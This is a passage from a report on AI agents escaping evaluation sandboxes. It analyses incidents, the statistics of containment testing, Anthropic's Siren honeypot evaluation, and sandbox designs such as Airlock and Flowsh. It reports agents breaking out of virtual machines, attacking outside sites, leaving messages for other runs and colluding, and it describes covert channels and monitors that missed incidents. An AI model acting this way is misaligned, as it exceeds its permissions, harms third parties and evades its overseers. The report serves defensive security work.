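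The institute's figure of 10 runs in 122 isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006. The institute knew that all 122 runs had internet access, and it used one very hard challenge, in some runs with a faulty prompt that made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. Anthropic searched every run that it thought *could* have reached the internet, which is a much broader group. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the institute's ten runs, out of the 43 in which it took part, so with an open connection and a hard enough task, it went out of bounds about one time in five. That rate seems a better guide than Anthropic's overall figure to what could happen if a sandbox that is supposed to be closed is miswired.

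### Telemetry and the Log4Shell precedent

The accounts by Check Point Research, AISI and OpenAI, and the July report by Anthropic, describe no case in which agents used logs or transcripts as a route out, although both leave every evaluation sandbox. The nearest case is from OpenAI's mirror, where agents left scripts that posted messages when the scoring program opened a file. It is comparable because a scorer, like a log reader, is a program outside the agent's control that handles what the agent produces.

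The security company that installed Claude's package made a similar mistake. Its scanner, built to examine untrusted software, ran that software on a machine with credentials and internet access.

In a well-known case from ordinary software, logged text alone was enough to trigger an outbound request. The flaw, soon nicknamed Log4Shell, became public in December 2021 and affected Log4j, a free library that many Java programs use to write their logs. Log4j searched each message for special expressions and replaced them with other values, and one type of expression made it contact a server named in the message. The server's reply could lead Log4j to load and run the attacker's code. Anyone who could get text into a log, for example by typing it into a search box or a game's chat, could make the logging machine send such a request.

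Log4j's developers had added the feature on purpose in 2013, but most people who used the library did not know that writing a log entry could open a network connection. A matrix based on the usual description of a logger, which receives text and stores it, would have had no mark for outgoing requests. The attacker also did not have to contact the vulnerable machine directly, because companies often collect logs from many programs in one place. Log4j's developers later removed this kind of lookup from log messages, but even before that fix, a firewall that stopped the log server from opening outside connections would have blocked the request.

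An agent writes most of its own logs, so it has far more influence over them than a stranger typing into a search box does. It can also influence a log's reader without exploiting any bug. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and found they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Nothing left the sandbox through the transcript in that case.

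### Which incidents come to light

All of this evidence comes from incidents that somebody noticed and then published. How they noticed varied a great deal.

| Incident | First noticed by | Time since the activity began | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September training run | OpenAI's monitoring | 15 minutes | An automatic alert |
| UK institute's evaluation | The institute's security team | 3 days | Traffic through Tor |
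| DSEWiki | A moderator of the wiki | 9 days | Spam on a quiet site |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | Anthropic | About 7 months | Transcripts gathered for an outside review |

Most of these agents were conspicuous because they filled a dormant wiki with thousands of pages or used a network that security teams watch for. An agent that sent one password through one name lookup would have set off none of these alarms, except perhaps the one in September. The victims were not a reliable source of warnings either, since the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

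A developer that notices an incident may not tell anyone else about it. OpenAI treated the attack on Hugging Face as a security incident and disclosed it quickly. According to SiliconANGLE, it classed the German wiki as misalignment, a type of problem it had traditionally described in research publications. The public learned of the wiki from outside researchers and from Reuters on 4 September. Reuters' sources said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The company has promised a framework for disclosing such behaviour.

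Outsiders have kept finding more agent activity. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers usually couldn't tell which company's agents were responsible. Fortune (2026) adds that researchers thought the agents on the newly discovered sites had permission to use the web, unlike those that attacked Hugging Face. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that agents it linked to OpenAI had edited wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) points out that the foundation discovered this itself. According to CPO Magazine, the Australian government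 learned only in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a national health portal in June.

The published cases can therefore show that a type of path exists, but not how often agents use it. They also make organizations that search for incidents and publish them look worse than those that do neither. Anthropic found its fourth incident only because it went back to its transcripts to prepare for an outside review.

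Even a very large search finds mainly what its designers thought to look for. A scan for web addresses suits an open internet connection, but two runs that communicate through directory names or free disk space may never mention an address. No timing channel appears in any of the incidents described here. Agents with a wiki or an open connection had no need to build one, and the alarms and searches that uncovered these cases would probably have missed it.

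## Deliberate tests and rebuilt sandboxes

An incident reveals a path only after an agent has used it and somebody has noticed. Evaluators can also attack their own sandbox, or have an agent attack it, and see what gets out. If the attack succeeds, the path exists. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) likewise argues that, in AI evaluations generally, each task a model completes sets a lower bound on its abilities. A failed attack doesn't prove that there is no path, since another tester, or the same one with more time, might have succeeded.

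### How much a failed search proves

Suppose 1,000 test agents search a sandbox for a way out and none finds one. If each had the same independent chance p of success, the probability of 1,000 failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the testers can be fairly confident that p is below that. But if they then launch 30,000 ordinary runs with the same chance of success, the expected number of escapes could be as high as 90.

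To be equally confident that N later runs have at most a 5% chance of *any* escape, the testers need about 60N failed searches, or 1.8 million for 30,000 runs. They can reduce that number by telling the test agents to look for a way out. If that makes them 1,000 times as likely to find one as an agent busy with a task, 1,800 failed searches are enough. But nobody knows the real ratio, and it would be much smaller when the comparison is with agents that are stuck on their tasks and already searching.

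The calculation is also optimistic. Copies of one model tend to try the same ideas, so 1,000 of them provide less evidence than 1,000 independent testers. The next model may succeed where all the copies failed. A test, like a search of old transcripts, can only detect the kinds of success that someone has arranged to look for.

### OpenAI's models against OpenAI's sandbox

Campbell (2026) reported on 23 October, in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, that OpenAI had stopped giving its frontier models internet access during training after the breaches of the summer and September. OpenAI built what it calls an offline world, put several layers of isolation around it, and had its strongest models attack the boundaries with a large amount of computing power. The company points out that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment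 training. A sandbox for these models therefore can't depend on their good behaviour.

The attacking agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These failures need different fixes. Two agents can exchange messages through a shared service without leaving their virtual machines, so a stronger machine boundary would not stop them. An agent that has escaped its machine may be able to reach services it was never meant to use.

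The escapes matter most for the classical methods because a proof or a matrix usually assumes that the virtual machine's boundary holds. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a similar result from the security company Trail of Bits, which tested GPT 5.6-Cyber. The model escaped often enough to convince the tester that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain an agent with strong hacking skills. Even running the machine with a display gave the agent more to attack, because a virtual machine imitates each part of a computer with code that may have a flaw. Evaluators can remove the display and any other device a test doesn't need, following the minimization that the designers of Digital's VAX kernel recommended. They should also repeat the matrix analysis on the assumption that the agent controls the host.

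OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defences. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, its strongest models now test the containment continually, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In September, the model kept running for two and a half hours after the alert. Thirty-five seconds is much shorter, but a channel of 100 bits per second could still carry 13 encryption keys in that time.

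OpenAI's tests showed that a sandbox its engineers had already strengthened still had paths out, but not how many are left. Continual testing is sensible because other paths may remain and any change to the software can open a new one.

Testing containment is dangerous because an agent that succeeds gets out of the sandbox. SandboxEscapeBench, an open-source benchmark from UK AISI dated March 2026, measures whether agents can break out of containers. To limit the danger, it runs each container inside a hardened virtual machine, so an agent that escapes the container still can't reach real systems. This protection depends on the security of the virtual machine, and results from OpenAI and Trail of Bits suggest that the most capable agents may need stronger containment.

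### Whether a model takes the way out

A sandbox can have an open path that no agent ever uses. OpenAI's testers looked for open paths, whereas Siren, an evaluation from Anthropic, measures whether models take paths that its designers left open on purpose. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes routine tasks in these weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help the agent finish.

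*Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Siren as having 26 flawed sandboxes, including ordinary containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait may be a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task description may stress urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but it never tells the agent to leave the sandbox or permits it to use anything outside it. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the flawed one. The models run without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

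Anthropic distinguishes between reaching outside, using what is there, and using it without reasonable authorisation. It counts only the last as misaligned. Mythos 5, the model behind most of the UK institute's incident in July, behaved in a misaligned way in 25.8% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%. The rate was 0.6% to 1.6% for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2, but these newer models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, considers the results more reassuring than the headline suggests because the newer models rarely misused what they found.

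That is a fair reading for someone worried about theft or sabotage, but the higher figure is more important for auditing egress paths. An agent that looks at an outside file and then leaves it alone has still received information, and one that contacts an outside server has still sent a request. If each run has a 21% chance of reaching through an open path, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 20 runs will do so. Evaluators should assume that agents will find and try an obvious open path.

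O'Rahilly and Kaviani also tested ways to discourage agents from reaching outside the sandbox. The simplest is to describe the sandbox and its limits in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before its task, and to tell the model to stop and report when it lacks permission. This reduced reaching outside by 68% to 96%, and brought it to about 2% or less for the newer models. The other two measures were "auto mode", which checks each action before it runs, and a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox. With all three together, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

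The success of Siren's prompt does not contradict Anthropic's earlier incidents, where a false sentence in the prompt failed to hold the models back. Siren's prompt describes the actual boundary and includes instructions for what the agent should do on meeting it. A reporting tool also gives a stuck agent an alternative to searching for another way to finish.

Even so, these measures only make a path less likely to be used; they don't remove it. At a rate of 2%, about 20 of 1,000 runs would still reach outside. Zero misaligned uses in 1,700 scenarios would be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.2%. Anthropic warns that the rates come from a particular test and don't predict behavior in ordinary use. It also warns that the measures can't replace correct configuration and repairs. It hasn't fully established why the newer models do better, though its researchers think that training on boundaries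 may have contributed. Disconnecting a cable works the same for every model, but a future model trained differently could lose the improvement seen in these tests.

### Coding scores before and after sealing

Siren and OpenAI's tests mostly concern agents reaching out of the sandbox. The best evidence about answers getting into it is Cursor's comparison of coding scores. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training coding agents, cites the account by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. When the company sealed the network and the repository history, one model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and another's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

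Many coding tests use bugs that programmers have already fixed in public projects. The fix may be on the web or in the repository history, the record of changes that comes with a project's code. An agent that finds the fix can copy it.

The first model's score fell by 14.1 percentage points and the second's by 20.7, so they lost about 16% and 28% of their original successes. The comparison resembles the definition of noninterference, applied to information flowing inward, because it removes outside influence and checks whether anything inside changes. The drops show that outside information was affecting the scores, even if nobody can tell how each piece got in.

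Some of the lost successes may have been honest, because an agent without a network also loses documentation and packages that an honest programmer would use. The combined figures also don't show how much each source contributed. Evaluators could measure this by running the same tasks with both sources open, with each one sealed separately, and with both sealed. They could then supply approved documentation from a fixed collection to see how many honest successes return.

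As the repository history shows, a firewall can't keep out an answer already in the sandbox. It also can't remove an answer the model memorised during training, so even the sealed scores may be too high. A matrix whose rows cover only network services would miss both problems.

Faulty tests can also give agents more reason to look elsewhere for answers, and sealing the sandbox doesn't correct the tests. Liu and colleagues examined 17,861 coding tasks and rewrote the descriptions of 1,233 whose tests required behaviour the descriptions never mentioned. An agent couldn't work out such a requirement from the original description, but it could find it in the published fix. For another 5,351 tasks, the tests gave full marks to a plausible but wrong solution.

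### Rebuilt sandboxes and the flows they remove

Since the summer, developers and researchers have changed their sandboxes or proposed new ones. The designs are easier to compare by the flows they remove than by the products they use.

| Design | What it removes or restricts | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Offline web cache | Requests to live sites, and their replies | Answers in the stored pages, and messages between runs if use changes the cache |
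| A package mirror for each run | Messages between runs through stored files and names | Delays from shared hardware, and the registry if the mirror is live |
| One-way log export | Replies from the logging system to the sandbox | Everything the agent writes in the logs |
| Start-up probe | Nothing by itself, but it can stop a run whose network is open | Paths it doesn't try, and paths that open later |
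| *Airlock* | Direct network and storage access, even after the agent takes over its virtual machine | Misuse of approved services, and some covert channels |
| *Flowsh* | Transfers of labelled data to people who may not read it | Harmful requests that carry no labelled data |

An offline cache removes the most exposure, because an agent can neither write to a live website nor receive instructions from one. Evaluators have to collect the pages beforehand, so some will be missing and others out of date. They also have to search the pages for solutions to the test, which sealing the sandbox was supposed to keep out. If all runs share one cache, requests must not change its contents.

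Giving each run its own mirror would have prevented the message boards at OpenAI. The runs can share one read-only set of packages, which avoids making thousands of full copies. Each run's changes go in a private layer on top, which the evaluators later delete. An agent can then write anything to its mirror without other agents seeing it. Delays on the shared disk may still leak information between runs.

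Cost makes such timing channels hard to avoid. In Arctic-SWE, each attempt at a task has its own container, but 252 containers can run at once on the spare capacity of a single machine. Liu and colleagues allow the containers' combined limits to exceed the machine's capacity because the containers rarely all need their full share at once. This saves hardware, but when several containers are busy, they slow one another down, and a sender can use that slowdown to signal through a timing channel. Separate machines or fixed shares would reduce the problem but leave much of the hardware idle.

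One-way export sends logs over a link that can't carry anything back, such as a network cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A compromised logging system then can't send the agent instructions or give it a route to other machines. Since the receiver can't acknowledge anything, the sender has to number the records and perhaps send each one twice. The link doesn't make the text it carries safe, so evaluators still have to restrict the programs that read the logs.

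#### Checks on the live system

A start-up probe, such as the one Arctic-SWE uses, runs before the agent begins and tries connections that should fail. For an offline sandbox, a thorough probe would try direct connections, name lookups and the cloud provider's own services, and would cancel the run if any of them worked. This takes little effort and catches the mistake behind Anthropic's incidents. It would not have caught the flaw in OpenAI's mirror unless the probe's designers had known about that flaw. Repeating the probe during a run helps catch paths that open later, as long as the agent can't tamper with the result.

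*Improving our alignment and security efforts* acknowledges that Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused internal ones. It then introduced clear limits in prompts, a process for verifying that a sandbox is sealed, and monitoring that can intervene during a run. After OpenAI's disclosure, it also decided to strengthen the sandbox itself, because a correctly sealed sandbox can still contain an unknown flaw.

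At UK AISI, by contrast, the agents misused access that the evaluators had granted them. On 1 October, the institute published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. It had promised to restrict access, which removes the paths its agents used to reach strangers, whereas live monitoring may shorten an incident but leaves those paths open.

#### Airlock

*Airlock*, a prototype from Imperial College London and Microsoft, is designed on the assumption that an agent will take over its own virtual machine, including the operating system. The agent's machine has only two external connections, one for files and one for messages, and both lead to a second virtual machine, the Airlock. The Airlock checks each file and network operation against a policy, holds the passwords and keeps the logs. Special hardware hides each machine's memory from the other and from the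 host computer.

The agent can therefore destroy everything on its side without changing the policy. If it reaches the network by another route, it still doesn't have the user's passwords. If it takes over the Airlock too, earlier log entries survive, because the design records evidence of them in an external ledger that only accepts additions.

In tests on a development board that approximates the intended hardware, network delay for small messages and file performance worsened by less than 15%. Network throughput fell by 51% to 70% compared with keeping the agent and its supervisor in one machine. The designers say this has a limited effect on typical tasks.

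The guarantee depends on the hardware, its built-in software and everything in the Airlock, including the code that handles the agent's requests. The designers describe remaining covert channels. The agent's machine still sends the host requests to imitate some parts of a computer, and a host working with the agent could read a message in the values or timing of those requests. The designers also exclude misuse of approved remote services. A package mirror would be such a service, so Airlock by itself would not have stopped agents from sending forged requests through OpenAI's mirror.

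#### Flowsh

*Flowsh* brings the labels of FIDES to the shell, where a planner can't tell in advance what a command will do. It updates a label as the command runs, based on which files and websites the command reads. A command may send requests to a public website until it reads a confidential file. A fixed list of approved sites can't enforce that rule. Flowsh holds file changes until the command ends, then applies or discards them. It has to check network requests before sending them because they can't be undone. Files keep their labels, so an agent can't remove a restriction by saving data and reading it the next day.

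This matters because people are poor at approving commands one by one. Flowsh's designers cite a figure from Anthropic that users accept about 93% of permission requests in its coding tool. They tested Flowsh against a loose sandbox that asked for approval of anything it could not guarantee was safe. On 17 office tasks, Flowsh cut approvals per completed task by a factor of 5.8, but the agent's completion rate was 7.9 percentage points lower. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, approvals per completed task fell by a factor of 22.5 and the completion rate by 9.7 points. None of the 19 attacks that hid instructions in data succeeded when Flowsh ran without approvals, even if the attacker controlled everything the model wrote after reading them.

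Flowsh assumes that the model and its instructions are trustworthy and that the danger comes from what the agent reads. Evaluators often have to assume instead that the model or its instructions can't be trusted. Labels could still protect specific secrets. If evaluators mark the scoring files as confidential, a command that reads them can no longer contact the web. But an agent that attacks a public website on its own initiative, without having read anything secret or untrusted, would break neither of Flowsh's two basic label rules, so evaluators would still need to limit which sites it can reach.

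### The dispute over whether a sandbox can be enough

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out the disagreement in September in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). He describes one camp of security specialists who think the developers simply need better infrastructure, because engineers already know how to build sandboxes that work. The other camp is alignment researchers, who think a sufficiently intelligent agent will always find a way past its limits, so the only solution is to make sure it doesn't want to.

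Based on the record up to September, Green sides with the security specialists. The developers had contained their agents so badly that nobody could tell whether the models or the infrastructure were to blame. Green interprets the OpenAI incident to mean that no security team clearly had the authority to overrule researchers on training and evaluation runs. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, likewise found that in most of the cases it reviewed, the agent had used network access that someone had granted deliberately or left open by mistake, rather than escaping from a sandbox.

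In the October tests, whose results Green did not have, OpenAI's agents still escaped from hardened virtual machines after the company had rebuilt its environment. This counts against the view that competent engineering with known methods would have been enough. But the agents found those escape paths in a deliberate test, and the company could repair them before resuming training. Security engineering normally works like this, and a sandbox doesn't have to be perfect on the first attempt to be useful.

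Green objects to relying on sandboxes mainly because useful agents need information. However strong the sandbox is, the evaluators have to let traffic through and decide which of it is harmful. People can't read all of it, so the evaluators need another model to inspect it. Green expects this model to be somewhat weaker and cheaper than the agent it watches, but it still needs some fraction of the agent's intelligence. The evaluators also have to trust it, so they face the alignment problem again. Green mentions the warning by Wijk and colleagues that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it was reviewing.

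This argument is strong for live web access and transcripts, where an agent can express almost anything, but much weaker for traffic that evaluators can fix in advance. A simple program can check that a request names one of 1,000 approved packages, and a mirror loaded before the run doesn't need to send any requests. How much a sandbox can achieve therefore depends on how much of an agent's traffic evaluators can limit to a fixed list or replace with preloaded copies.

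An anonymous engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, whom Green quotes, doubts that this is practical for a whole research programme. Models may need hundreds of tools, package downloads, other computers and sometimes the internet. Thousands of researchers build and alter the environments, and each change can invalidate an assumption that the security depends on. The engineer concludes that containment is much harder than "just putting it in a sandbox". This objection is mainly about upkeep. That is a reason to use a boundary that researchers can't alter from inside an experiment and to run automatic probes after every change, since no team could redo a full matrix by hand each time.

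*Airlock* takes the security camp's view that training a model to behave well reduces the risk but offers no firm guarantee. It therefore proposes treating the agent as potentially malicious and enforcing the rules outside it. Siren's results are consistent with this view. The newer models behaved far better than Mythos 5 but still reached outside in a fifth to a third of the tempting scenarios.

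Green worries most about agents that are too obedient. In the OpenAI incident, one agent had decided that attacking Hugging Face was "clearly unethical", but changed its mind when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Instructions could spread in the same way between personal agents that read one another's emails and documents, without any of them leaving its sandbox. Green thinks neither camp has dealt with this. Separate mirrors and caches would at least cut off the messages inside an evaluation, but they can't do so for agents whose job is to communicate.

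A sandbox also can't prevent harm through a service that the agent is supposed to use. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a consumer agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation after finding that the booking system did not check who was cancelling. The remedy was a permission check in the booking system.

### What sealing costs in realism

Closing these paths makes some tests less realistic. The OpenAI engineer says leaving out important parts of a task can teach a model behaviour that fails in the real world. Green adds that evaluations work best when the agent isn't sure it is being evaluated, and a completely sealed environment reveals that it is. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere, which is a particular problem for evaluations such as Siren.

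An open connection doesn't reliably solve this, though, because models in Anthropic's incidents were on the real internet and still explained away the evidence that it was real.

How much realism is lost depends on the task. A coding test needs packages and documentation, which evaluators can supply from fixed copies, and Cursor's comparison suggests that an open network can make the score less meaningful. A research task can use stored pages unless it depends on current news. For hacking tests, evaluators can build imitation companies and internet services inside an outer sandbox, much as Siren does with its bait. The imitation will be simpler than the real thing, but an agent that attacks the wrong target won't harm anyone outside the sandbox.

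Some questions need the live internet, such as how an agent treats strangers who reply to it. Evaluators could reserve live access for a small number of runs that test such questions, keep credentials and other runs out of the agent's reach, and have someone watching who can stop a run. The UK institute's incident in July shows why even a small number of runs needs that supervision.
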